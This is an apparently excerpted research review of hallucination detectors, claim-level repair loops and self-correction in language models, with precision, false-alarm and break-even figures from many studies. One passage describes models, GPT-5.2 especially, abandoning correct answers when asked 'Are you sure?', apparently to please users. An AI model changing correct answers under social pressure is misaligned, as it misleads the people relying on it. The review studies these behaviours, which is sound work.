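The measured *f* may also not carry over to other settings. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that hallucination rates differ so much between RAGTruth's tasks that a detector may be able to predict the label from features of the task. In the full collection, a program that flagged every data-to-text answer and nothing else would have 69% precision and catch 56% of the faulty answers without checking any facts. Data-to-text makes up a third of the test set but 63% of the answers that the Leiden detector flagged. Recognising the task would not help a detector in a system that only answers questions.

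Kovács and Recski (2025) trained a similar detector, LettuceDetect, on the same data and got similar results. Its overall precision (80.4%) and sensitivity (78.1%) are almost the same. Its precision is 90% on data-to-text tasks but only 66% on question answering.

### Checking single claims

In the second stage, a rule-based program splits the 916 flagged answers into 7,926 claims. The language model Qwen-2.5-32B reads each claim with the source text and predicts whether the answer to "is this supported?" is "Yes" or "No". The system turns the two probabilities into a score:

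P(support) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

It flags the claim if the score is below 0.50.

Mulakkayala and colleagues located 6,921 of the claims in the original answers, and 1,206 of these overlapped an annotated hallucination. The verifier ranked claims well, with an AUC of 0.881, and it caught 1,035 of the 1,206, or 86%. But 1,549 of the 2,584 claims it flagged overlapped no annotated error, so its precision was 40%. The false alarm rate *f* was 27%, or 1,549 of the 5,715 claims with no annotated error.

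A stricter threshold helped little. The last column of the table gives the precision calculated for text in which 5% of claims are unsupported.

| Flag if the score is below | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision | Precision at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91% | 39% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.50 (used) | 86% | 27% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.10 | 79% | 19% | 46% | 18% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.10 would have avoided 451 of the verifier's 1,549 apparent false alarms but missed 83 more hallucinations, and more than half of the remaining flags would still have been false alarms. The other 1,098 apparent false alarms had scores below 0.10, so the verifier's confidence was often high even when its verdict differed from the annotators' labels.

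The same threshold also flagged 50% of the claims in answers to questions but 34% of those in summaries.

With nearly nine claims per answer and an *f* of 27%, almost every answer receives at least one flag. The system edited 98.1% of the 740 faulty answers and 83.5% of the 176 clean ones, so the second stage left only 29 of the wrongly flagged clean answers unedited. If 5% of 1,000 answers were faulty and both stages kept their error rates, the system would edit just under 40 faulty answers and about 80 clean ones.

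### Deleting, replacing or rewriting

Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three ways to repair a flagged claim. In one answer, a model wrote that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported the 15 years but not the date. Deletion removed the whole claim. Substitution replaced it with the most similar passage in the source, which was about the possible prison term. For the third method, a smaller Qwen model rewrote the claim as "She could face 15 years in prison."

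A replacement must pass what the researchers call a *do-no-harm gate*, which rejects any text with a number, date or name that is missing from the source. The verifier then checks the edited text again. If a rewrite fails, the system tries a substitution, and if that fails too, it deletes the claim. Of 3,014 flagged claims, 913 ended as accepted rewrites, 459 as substitutions and 1,642 as deletions. The total includes some claims that the researchers could not locate in the annotated text.

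The gate makes a repair less likely to add a new error, but it does not protect a correct claim that the verifier flagged by mistake. When no replacement passes the gate, the system deletes the claim, so a stricter gate would lead it to delete more correct text.

Three AI judges marked unsupported passages in the answers before and after repair. An answer counts as hallucinatory if a judge marks anything in it. Before repair, Qwen-2.5-32B judged 94% of the 916 answers hallucinatory, Llama-3.1-70B 91% and Gemma-2-27B 99%. The last three columns show how far those shares fell, in percentage points.

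| Repair | Text kept | Claims kept | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 64% | 62% | 39 | 26 | 4 |
| Substitution | 75% | 72% | 32 | 22 | 3 |
| Rewriting | 80% | 79% | 28 | 21 | 2 |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, although Llama's difference between substitution and rewriting could be due to chance. Deletion reduced judged hallucination most and kept the least text. It cut the share of unsupported claims from 17% to 4%, according to the human annotations.

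Deletion cannot make a correct claim wrong, so its break rate is zero and it lowers the error rate at any base rate. But it also loses information, and deleting every claim would remove all hallucinations but leave no answer. Here, deletion removed three claims without an annotated error for every two that had one.

The amount of text kept doesn't measure quality either. In one restaurant description, the system replaced a claim that the ambience was "classy and casual" with a sentence from the source calling the menu "too scattered and overwhelming". The new sentence passed the gate because the source contained it, and it counted as retained text, but the description lost its claim about the ambience. The researchers did not measure whether the edited answers were complete, useful or fluent.

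### Were the false alarms real errors?

Some of the apparent false alarms may be hallucinations that the annotators missed. Before repair, the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges marked unsupported text in 74%, 78% and 98% of the 176 "clean" answers, respectively.

If Qwen were wrong about all of those answers, its false-positive rate would be 74%, and it should still flag about 74% of answers after a perfect repair. After deletion, it flagged only 54%. One explanation is that many of the "clean" answers did contain unsupported text, which deletion removed. Another is that deletion shortened the answers, giving Qwen less text to misjudge.

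The judges' verdicts are weak evidence. Their agreement with one another, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.07 to 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemma flagged more than 94% of the answers whether or not the system had repaired them. As the verifier, Qwen-2.5-32B had accepted every claim that survived deletion, but as a judge of whole answers it found unsupported text in more than half of what was left.

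Human reviewers provide better evidence that the labels are incomplete. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, had a language model check the labels of 2,675 answers from the RAGTruth test set. Two of the researchers then reviewed the 1,546 answers where the model disagreed with the original annotators. They found 1.68 times as many hallucinations as the annotators had, including at least one in each of 676 answers that had none marked. Many were small. For example, one source reported that 100 people had fallen ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the answer read "100 passengers and 5 crew".

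With the new labels, LettuceDetect's precision rose from 80% to 91%, so about half of its apparent false alarms were real errors. Its sensitivity fell from 78% to 55%, because the reviewers also found many hallucinations that it missed.

The higher precision does not mean that the detector would do better on text with few errors. If the number of faulty answers also rose by a factor of 1.68, the base rate went from 35% to about 59%, which is enough to explain the gain. If both tests used the larger version of LettuceDetect, *s*/*f* fell only from about 7.7 to about 6.7. At a base rate of 5%, precision would be below 30% with either set of labels. But the stricter labels would also raise the base rate in ordinary use, so the base rate for GPT-4's answers to questions might be well above 5%.

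Relabelling has its own bias, because the reviewers looked mainly where a language model had suggested an error, and such suggestions are often wrong. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with the original labels in four test sets. The models disagreed with 18% to 39% of the labels, and experts found 6% to 21% of the labels wrong. The models were right in 28% to 62% of the disagreements, depending on the test set.

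If the same range applied to the Leiden verifier's 1,549 disputed flags, about 430 to 950 would mark real errors. Precision would then be 57% to 77% instead of 40%, and *f* would be 12% to 21% instead of 27%. These estimates are rough because the tasks and models differ, but they suggest that missing labels explain a large part, but not all, of the false alarms.

It is sometimes unclear whether a summary is faithful to its source. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues re-examined 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled consistent with their sources. They found errors in 128 and dropped 88 others because annotators couldn't decide whether the suggested errors were real. The language models they tested also tended to report omitted details as errors, even when told to check only what the summary contained.

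People also make many mistakes at this task. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), trained annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two agreed.

It is therefore unclear whether the Leiden system harmed the clean answers, because its edits would be improvements if the annotators had overlooked unsupported statements. The system edited about 147 of these answers, and deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each. Across all 176 clean answers, deletion kept 75% of the text and rewriting kept 90%. Most of the disputed flags, at least 1,150 of 1,549, were in answers that did contain an annotated hallucination.

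To settle this, people would need to compare the answers before and after repair without knowing which was which. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes a small human check of a similar system, in which Llama 2 revised 450 of its own RAGTruth answers. Two people rated 45 outputs and, like the AI judges, found fewer hallucinations after revision. But the hallucination rate does not measure how much correct text the revision removed.

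### Choosing between two answers

A system can also use a detector to choose between answers instead of editing them. Niu and colleagues took two models' answers to each of 450 prompts and used a detector to choose the one with fewer flagged passages. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 9.8% of answers chosen at random contained a hallucination, compared with 5.6% of those chosen with the detector. These rates come from the human annotations, not an AI judge, and would leave out any hallucinations the annotators missed.

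A false alarm does much less damage here than in a repair system. At worst, the reader gets the other model's answer, which is usually correct when the base rate is low. The method works less well when both models often hallucinate. For Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, choosing the answer with fewer flagged passages reduced the hallucination rate from 52% to 41%. Accepting only answers with no flags reduced it to 19%, but both answers had flags for 122 of the 450 prompts.

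## Cardiology answers verified and rewritten claim by claim

The Leiden researchers relied on labels that missed many errors, so it remained unclear how much correct text their system spoiled. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) built a similar system for questions about heart disease and then checked every first-round flag by hand.

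Their test has 160 questions on four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC): 100 describe a patient and 60 ask for a fact. GPT-5.4 answers in six or seven sentences, and GPT-4.1-mini, a weaker model that costs about a twentieth as much, splits the answer into claims. For each claim about the guidelines, a search program finds the five most similar passages, and GPT-4.1-mini uses them to label the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrites the answer to fix the refuted claims, and GPT-4.1-mini splits and checks the whole new version. The loop ends when no claim is labeled refuted, or after three rewrites. The team ran every question three times under each of four search settings, which gave 1,920 final answers.

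A hallucination here is a claim that contradicts the guidelines. The system flags only refuted claims, so it passes statements that the guidelines don't cover and any statement about the individual patient.

### More than half the flags were false alarms

The verifier flagged 606 claims in the first round, and 284 of them contradicted the guidelines. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, so the verifier was wrong to flag them. Fifty more were correct according to an outside source, and the guidelines did not contradict them. The remaining 37 followed a different version of a guideline from the one in the collection. Masimov and colleagues count only the 284 as real hallucinations, for a precision of 47%. A hospital that wants current recommendations might also count the version mismatches as errors, which would raise precision to 53%.

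Precision varied little with the search settings. It was 44.7% when the program searched large passages from all four guidelines and 50.6% when it searched small passages from the relevant section. Even that difference could be due to chance.

Most of the real hallucinations were close to correct. The 284 flags came from 59 distinct errors, of which 25 changed a number such as a dose or threshold. Another 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, for example by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". Only six cited a part of the guidelines for something it does not contain.

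To find out what the verifier missed, a physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any model's verdict, and found five wrong. The sample overrepresented claims that a second model disputed. After correcting for this, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 (95% confidence interval 95 to 963).

The paper does not give the verifier's false-positive rate, but its figures allow a rough estimate. The estimate assumes that the 14,274 claims are the ones the verifier accepted in the first round. The paper does not state this outright, though the physician's sample came from that round. The table counts outside-source claims and version mismatches as correct.

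| First-round claims (estimate) | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 284 | about 450 | about 740 |
| Correct | 322 | about 13,820 | about 14,140 |

On this estimate, about 5% of the claims were wrong, and the verifier flagged about 2% of the correct ones. Its specificity was about 98%, yet more than half of its flags were false alarms. A flag multiplied the odds of an error by about 17, raising them from 1:19 to slightly less than even. The verifier judged about 94.8% of claims correctly, slightly below the 95.1% accuracy of a program that never flags anything.

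The estimated false-positive rate hardly changes across the confidence interval, because there are so many correct claims. The other two rates are much less certain. The base rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 8.4%, and sensitivity from 23% to 75%.

The Leiden verifier's false-positive rate was more than ten times as high, probably partly because it flagged any claim that seemed unsupported, while the cardiology system flagged a claim only if it found a contradiction.

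### How a false alarm becomes an error

Suppose an answer correctly gives a threshold of 170 beats per minute, and the verifier refutes it after reading a passage about a different condition. GPT-5.4 receives the claim and the verifier's one-sentence reason, with instructions to fix that problem and keep everything else. The guidelines contain no better number. GPT-5.4 may change 170 to something wrong, or replace it with a vaguer phrase that the verifier accepts. If it does neither, the verifier may keep refuting the claim until no rewrites remain. Masimov and colleagues found all three outcomes in their audit.

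They grouped repeated flags on the same claim into 160 cases and followed each case to the final answer.

| Outcome | Hallucinations | Verifier errors | Other source or version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final claim correct | 38 | 18 | 9 |
| Claim weakened | 8 | 17 | 11 |
| Rewriting introduced an error | 4 | 15 | 0 |
| Claim kept despite the flag | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Still refuted after the last rewrite | 6 | 8 | 1 |
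| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 59 | 75 | 26 |

Of the 75 correct claims that the verifier mistakenly refuted, 15 became wrong, a break rate of 20%, and another 17 became weaker. A weakened claim may still be true, so it doesn't raise the error rate, but a doctor who needs an exact threshold can no longer get it from the claim. Of the 18 claims that rested on an outside source, 11 were also weakened.

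The final answers contained 76 claims that the verifier still refuted. Masimov and colleagues judged 49 of them wrong and the other 27 correct. Of the 49 errors, 26 were hallucinations that the loop had failed to fix, 17 (35%) had been introduced by correction, 3 came from other guideline versions and 3 were new.

### Why convergence is not correctness

A loop *converges* when the verifier no longer refutes any claim in the latest version of the answer. Between 85% and 95% of the loops converged, depending on the search setting. When a loop converges, the rewrite may have fixed the error or made the claim too vague to refute, or the verifier may have missed the error on the second reading.

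If the verifier is inconsistent, the loop can converge without correcting anything. Suppose the verifier catches a certain wrong claim 40% of the time and the rewriter never changes it. After the first flag, the claim goes through up to three more checks, and the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.4³, or 94%, which is about as often as the real loops converge. This estimate is somewhat high, because a claim that the verifier has already flagged is probably easier than average to flag again.

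Some harmful rewrites probably passed the final check in this way. Masimov and colleagues classify 44 of the original flags as cases where correction caused harm, but only 17 of the claims that the verifier still refuted at the end were errors introduced by correction.

More rounds cannot remove errors that the verifier always misses. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) makes this argument about loops that train a model on a verifier's corrections. If the verifier stays the same, training reduces the errors it can detect, but the errors it misses stay at their original level unless the training happens to reduce some of them too. The error rate that users experience therefore levels off above zero. The verifier also misses a larger share of the errors when the writing model is much stronger than the verifier, as in the cardiology system.

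A designer can still send a claim to a human reviewer when repeated correction fails to settle it. *VERGE* (2026) describes a system that extracts symptoms of colorectal cancer from clinical notes and allows up to five rounds of correction. Its verifier flagged 367 claims. The label changed for 80 of them and ended up unchanged for 226. For another 59, it switched back and forth until the rounds ran out. The system sent those 59, and two with technical faults, to a human reviewer. Together they made up only 1.5% of all the claims it processed.

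### How much the loop helped

Masimov and colleagues consider the loop a clear success. They found a genuine error in only 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) and conclude that the system cut hallucinated content by roughly a factor of ten. That comparison sets 284 wrong claims against 32 wrong answers. The number of wrong claims fell from 284 to 49, nearly a factor of six.

Both sides of the comparison count only errors the verifier flagged. If about 450 other wrong claims passed the first check and stayed in the text, up to 24% of the final answers contained one (confidence interval 5% to 50%). But the five errors the physician found were all small. For instance, two answers gave a threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of 170, and another left 130 out of a blood-pressure range that should include it.

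The repair formula from the chemistry section gives a rough estimate of the loop's overall effect. The loop fixed 38 of 59 hallucinations, so *r* is about 64%, and it broke 15 of the 101 other cases, so *b* is about 15%. At those rates it would fix about 183 of the 284 flagged hallucinations and break about 48 of the 322 correct claims. The share of wrong claims would fall from 4.9% to 4.0%, which is much less than a tenfold reduction. The improvement is small mainly because the verifier missed most of the errors.

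The loop still fixed nearly four claims for each one it broke. With these values of *r* and *b*, it would break even at a precision of 19%, and the verifier's was 47%. If the verifier's error rates stayed the same, the loop would do more harm than good only when fewer than about 1.4% of the claims were wrong.

A similar system for cancer guidelines had far fewer false alarms. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o for every step and had medically trained raters compare the answers before and after correction.

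| Questions | Sensitivity | Precision | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to tune the system | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Real tumour-board cases | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

When tuning the system, Vladika and colleagues chose a prompt with worked examples that raised sensitivity from 44% to 78% but lowered precision from 95% to 61%. They reasoned that the rewriting step could filter out false alarms. With GPT-4o it usually did, introducing no errors into the correct facts that the verifier had flagged in three of the four sets. In the tumour-board cases, it made 17% of those facts wrong.

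Other models were less reliable at this step. On the prostate questions, Llama 3 70B falsified half of the correct facts it had flagged and MedGemma 27B falsified 44%, although each had flagged only a few. OpenBioLLM 70B had a precision of 88% and falsified none, yet it made five of the 50 answers worse and improved only two. These are too few to show that it was harmful overall, but it seems that an answer can get worse even when the individual corrections are sound, perhaps when the model works them back into the text.

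### Two verifiers that make the same mistakes

Rewriting a claim only if a second model also refutes it would raise precision from 47% to only 61%, and the system would miss 50 real hallucinations that the first model had caught. Masimov and colleagues gave the 606 claims flagged by GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4, with the same prompt and passages. GPT-5.4 upheld 234 of the 284 correct flags, but also 113 of the 235 verifier errors. Including outside-source claims and version mismatches, it upheld 383 flags in total.

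GPT-5.4 raises few false alarms on its own. It refuted 11 of a sample of 300 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted. The physician judged eight of those 11 claims correct, which gives a false-positive rate of about 3%. But GPT-5.4 also upheld 149 of GPT-4.1-mini's 322 false alarms. If the two models' mistakes were independent, it would have upheld only about nine, and the two models together would have had a precision of 96%.

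The two models also tend to miss the same errors. GPT-5.4 refuted 82% of the hallucinations that the first verifier had caught, but only about a third of the errors that the first verifier had accepted. The second figure weights the physician's sample to match all accepted claims, and it is rough because the physician found only five errors. Masimov and colleagues are more optimistic, because GPT-5.4 refuted three of those five and called a fourth unverifiable. But the physician reviewed every claim that GPT-5.4 disputed and less than a third of the rest, so errors that GPT-5.4 had caught were over-represented.

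Shared evidence probably explains much of this correlation. If the search program returns a passage about the wrong group of patients, the passage misleads both models in the same way. Both models also come from OpenAI, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more of their errors when they come from the same developer or are individually accurate. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so it may have accepted some wrong claims by repeating the mistakes it made when writing them.

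Some of the apparent agreement on false alarms may come from the audit. The physician re-examined the cases the team had labelled hallucinations and reclassified three of 62, but the study describes no similar review of the verifier errors. Some of the 113 claims that both models refuted could be real hallucinations. If all of them were, precision would be 66% for the first verifier and 91% for the two models together. Masimov and colleagues plan to re-examine these claims.

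Choosing a judge from another company may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On average, the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The errors of a leading model and a small open-weight one had a correlation of 0.07, but the small models were right only two-thirds of the time.

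Larger panels have the same limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right 99.99% of the time.

### What repeated runs add

A single run flagged only 36% to 41% of the 59 known hallucinations. Counting an error as caught if any of three runs flagged it, the system caught 71% to 80%. This is close to the 76% (1 − 0.62³) expected from three independent runs that each catch 38%. A run cost less than two cents, and Masimov and colleagues recommend three runs where missing an error would be serious.

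The gain may be smaller in practice, because each run appears to have started with a newly written answer. Some of the errors that a run "missed" may not have been in its answer, and finding an error in one answer doesn't help someone who reads another. Checking the same answer three times would show how much repetition improves the verification itself.

Repeating the verification also adds false alarms. Of the 160 cases that the verifier flagged at least once in any run or setting, 37% were real hallucinations, compared with 47% of the individual flags, because the verifier flagged real hallucinations more often than correct claims. Requiring agreement between settings reduces false alarms. Of the cases flagged under all four search settings, 56% were real, but they included only 31 of the 59 hallucinations. Of the cases flagged under just one setting, 26% were real.

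Flags of this quality can still help a person choose what to check. Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, checked 1,431 entries in CIViC, a public database that links cancer mutations to published evidence. They ran a small Llama model three times on each entry and flagged the entry if any verdict contradicted it. Experts could assess 245 of the 278 flagged entries, and 37% of those needed correction or rejection or already had a revision pending. In a random sample of 90 entries, the system had flagged 14, including four of the seven that had errors. Reisle and colleagues estimate that editors could find more than half of all errors by reading fewer than a fifth of the entries.

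## Models that check and revise their own answers

The cardiology verifier had access to the guidelines, but many systems prompt a model to review its own answer and fix any mistakes without a search tool, database or second model. Researchers call this *intrinsic self-correction*. In this repair loop, the model is its own detector, and both the flag and the repair come from information the model already has.

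*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early study, found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. Other studies had reported gains, but according to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), critics found that some of those gains depended on an answer key. If an answer key determines which answers the model revises, the false-positive rate *f* is zero and no correct answer can be made wrong.

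More recent studies count the answers that revision fixes separately from those it breaks. Their results differ widely between tasks and models.

### Problems that were not there

*MatSciBench* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, on 1,025 textbook questions in materials science. Each model answered, looked for problems in its answer and then revised it. Revision made 342 answers worse and 233 better, which lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points.

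In 69.6% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong, the model had criticised something that was right. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of false alarm "false problem identification". Excessive changes to rounding or precision caused another 8.7% of these cases, and new calculation errors caused 6.9%. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had usually just repeated it.

About a third of the answers were wrong before revision, so the models fixed about 14% of their wrong answers (*s·r*) and broke about 10% of their correct ones (*f·b*). Under the break-even condition from the chemistry section, revision at these rates helps only if more than about 42% of answers start out wrong.

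Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on easy questions, 1.8 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones. The base rate helps explain this order, because the model starts with more correct answers to break and fewer wrong ones to fix on easy questions. If the rate of breaking correct answers and the rate of fixing wrong ones each stayed constant across difficulty levels, initial error rates of 31%, 34% and 37% would produce these three losses. The real error rates probably differed more than that. If so, wrong answers to hard questions must also have been harder to fix, or revision would have raised accuracy on them.

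In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) used self-critique as a control for their database loop. On formation energies, self-critique corrected 35 wrong answers but made 55 correct ones wrong, raising the error rate from 31% to 38%. On formulas and crystal structures, it changed the error rate by at most one percentage point. Having the models write and answer their own checking questions before revising did no better.

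The break-even point follows from such counts:

break-even odds = odds before revision × (answers broken / answers fixed)

For formation energies, this again gives an error rate of about 42%. The database loop had corrected more than twice as many formation energies as it made wrong, so the improvement came from the outside evidence rather than the extra turn. In MatSciBench, letting the models write and run Python code raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points for four of the five, while self-correction lowered accuracy for four of the five.

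### Checking again and again

Models are especially likely to miss their own errors. In tests on medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that all six models tested accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even though they weren't told which model had written each answer.

Repeated checking can raise sensitivity, but it may also lead the model to reject more correct answers. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open-weight models check and revise their answers until they accepted one or ran out of rounds. In later rounds, the models flagged a larger share of the wrong answers, but specificity collapsed. Correct answers that the models rejected stayed in the loop, where a revision could make them wrong. This drop in specificity is probably in part a selection effect,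 since the correct answers that a model recognises easily leave the loop at the first check.

The problem did not show in the models' overall accuracy as checkers, which stayed mostly between 60% and 80%. Suppose 30% of the initial answers are wrong, and a model flags 60% of those and accepts 75% of the correct ones. Its verdicts are right 70.5% of the time. If 80% of the answers still being checked later are wrong, the model can flag 85% of those, accept only 10% of the correct ones, and still be right 70% of the time.

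Samanta and colleagues also tried taking nine verdicts at each round instead of one.

| Revise if | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single check finds an error | 68% | 67% | 6.2% | 10.9% |
| Any of nine checks does | 95% | 31% | 8.1% | 21.4% |
| Most of nine do | 70% | 70% | 6.3% | 12.7% |
| All nine do | 35% | 95% | 3.5% | 6.0% |

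Requiring all nine checks to agree raised specificity from 67% to 95%, but it reduced fixes almost as much as breakages. At the rates in the first and last rows, revision improves accuracy only if more than about 63% of answers start out wrong.

A method called Thought-ICS changes how a model repairs its answers. The model writes its reasoning one step at a time. If it later judges the answer wrong, it names the first faulty step, and the system deletes that step and everything after it. The model then continues from there. According to the consensus of three stronger models, larger models usually named a step early enough to remove the whole error. When the remaining steps were sound, the new attempt was two to four times as likely to succeed. When the system used an answer key to decide which answers to revise, accuracy rose by 20% to 40%.

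Without the key, false alarms remained a problem. Some loops ended because the model called the answer wrong but could not find a faulty step, and in those cases 51% of answers went from right to wrong. When loops ran out of rounds, 77% did. The improved version therefore returns the original answer in both situations and keeps a revision only if the model accepts it. With this change, the method corrected more answers than it made wrong in nearly every round. It also beat two older self-correction methods on seven of the eight models.

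### Answers that are easy to check

Self-correction works much better when checking an answer is easier than finding it. Stav and colleagues tested five models on SAT, a logic problem in which the solver must set each variable to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. After revision, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 76% to 94% correct and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%, and neither changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

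The models had no outside evidence here, but each formula contained everything they needed to test an answer. On 23 other reasoning tasks, revision also tended to help more where two AI judges had rated the answers easy to verify (a correlation of 0.65). Accuracy rose by 16 points on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to match people with attributes, and fell by 4 points on movie recommendations.

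Initial accuracy barely predicted the gain across those 23 tasks (a correlation of 0.05). Across very different tasks, the rates at which models fix wrong answers and make correct answers wrong vary so much that they can outweigh the base rate. The MatSciBench questions were all of a similar kind, so the base-rate explanation can still hold there.

A model that is very poor at revising can still improve its accuracy if enough of its first answers are wrong. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, DeepSeek V3.1 first got 27 of 200 right. When it revised its answers, it changed 17 of those to wrong ones but corrected 30 of the 173 it had missed, so accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20%. Some of the corrections were probably lucky guesses.

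### Reasoning models change fewer answers

The five models in MatSciBench answered without long reasoning, but reasoning models review their work before they reply. This review seems to do slightly more good than harm. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models on mathematics problems and marked each point where a model reached a possible answer. More than 90% of the later checks left the answer unchanged, and mostly under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate than the first ones. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, although easy problems have fewer errors to find.

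A further review after the answer adds little. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's checks after its first answer corrected only five failed answers, all by changing the format. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* had Phi-4-reasoning-plus review its answers to 1,319 arithmetic problems. The model corrected 27 wrong answers but made 31 correct ones wrong. Those 31 were only 2.5% of its correct answers, but they outnumbered the corrections because more than 92% of its answers were correct to begin with. A length limit cut off the reasoning behind about half of the initial answers, so the result might differ with a higher limit.

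Two other models in that study show the effect of the base rate. Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic and Llama 3.1 70B on reading comprehension each fixed 35% of their wrong answers. The 8B model changed 19% of its correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 5% for the 70B model. Yet the 8B model's accuracy rose by 25.5 points, because 83% of its original answers were wrong, while the 70B model's accuracy fell by 1.1 points, because only 11% of its original answers were wrong.

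Part of the smaller model's gain may come from changes in format. As with the physical constants in the chemistry tests, a revision can count as a repair merely because the grading program can now read the answer. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) found that such format effects were often larger than real changes of answer. With two very large models, revision appeared to raise accuracy by as much as 27.5 points, but when the program could read both the original and revised answers, the net gain was exactly zero. Llama 3.1 8B's initial accuracy of 17% is suspiciously low, given that the related Llama 3.2 solved 84% of the arithmetic problems in Reitich's experiment.

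Chen and colleagues also found that models with 4 to 12 billion parameters rarely changed the content of an answer, while those with 2 billion or fewer often did, frequently for the worse. This agrees with the results for reasoning models. Stronger models seem to raise fewer false alarms about their own answers, so losses like those in MatSciBench probably overstate how much a neutral request to review would harm current models' output.

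The errors that strong models make may also be harder for them to correct. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) found that a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 17% of its errors, compared with 27% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for Claude 3 Haiku. The DeepSeek model made only 30 errors, so the difference could be due to chance.

The wording of the request matters too. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked models "Are you sure?" after each of 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. Gemini 3 Pro corrected seven wrong answers and changed two correct ones to wrong ones. The corresponding counts were ten and nine for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and six and 72 for GPT-5.2. The question doesn't indicate whether the answer is wrong, but a model trained to please users may respond as if it did. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, prompts that pushed models to switch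 answers also did more harm than neutral ones.

### Where revision gains and where it loses

Developers can train a model to leave correct answers alone. *REIN* (2026) describes a model trained to reflect on a draft and withhold answers it can't support. The model fixed 82 of 747 wrong drafts and turned only 22 of 2,454 correct drafts into wrong answers, although it may also have withheld some correct answers. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that its trained models were more accurate than some methods that self-corrected more often.

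A system can also use methods outside the model to limit the damage from bad revisions. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) has a model revise several answers to the same question and then takes a vote, so one bad revision need not affect the result. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* tested a small program that decides whether to revise, using signals such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on reading comprehension, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 81% to 72%, while revising selectively raised it to 86%. But choosing among never revising, always revising and revising selectively still lowered accuracy in 10 of 82 combinations of model and task.

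Revision without outside evidence has raised accuracy either when many of the initial answers were wrong or when the model hardly ever changed a correct answer to a wrong one. The last column of the table gives the initial error rate above which each model's revisions would raise its accuracy.

| Model and task | Wrong at the start | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers broken | Break-even error rate |
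|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, expert questions | 87% | 17% | 63% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 83% | 35% | 19% | 35% |
| Five models, materials science | 33% | 14% | 10% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 24% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| REIN, trained reflection | 23% | 11% | 0.9% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, open-ended reasoning tasks | 19% | 9% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reading comprehension | 11% | 35% | 5% | 13% |
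| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, arithmetic | 7.5% | 27% | 2.5% | 9% |

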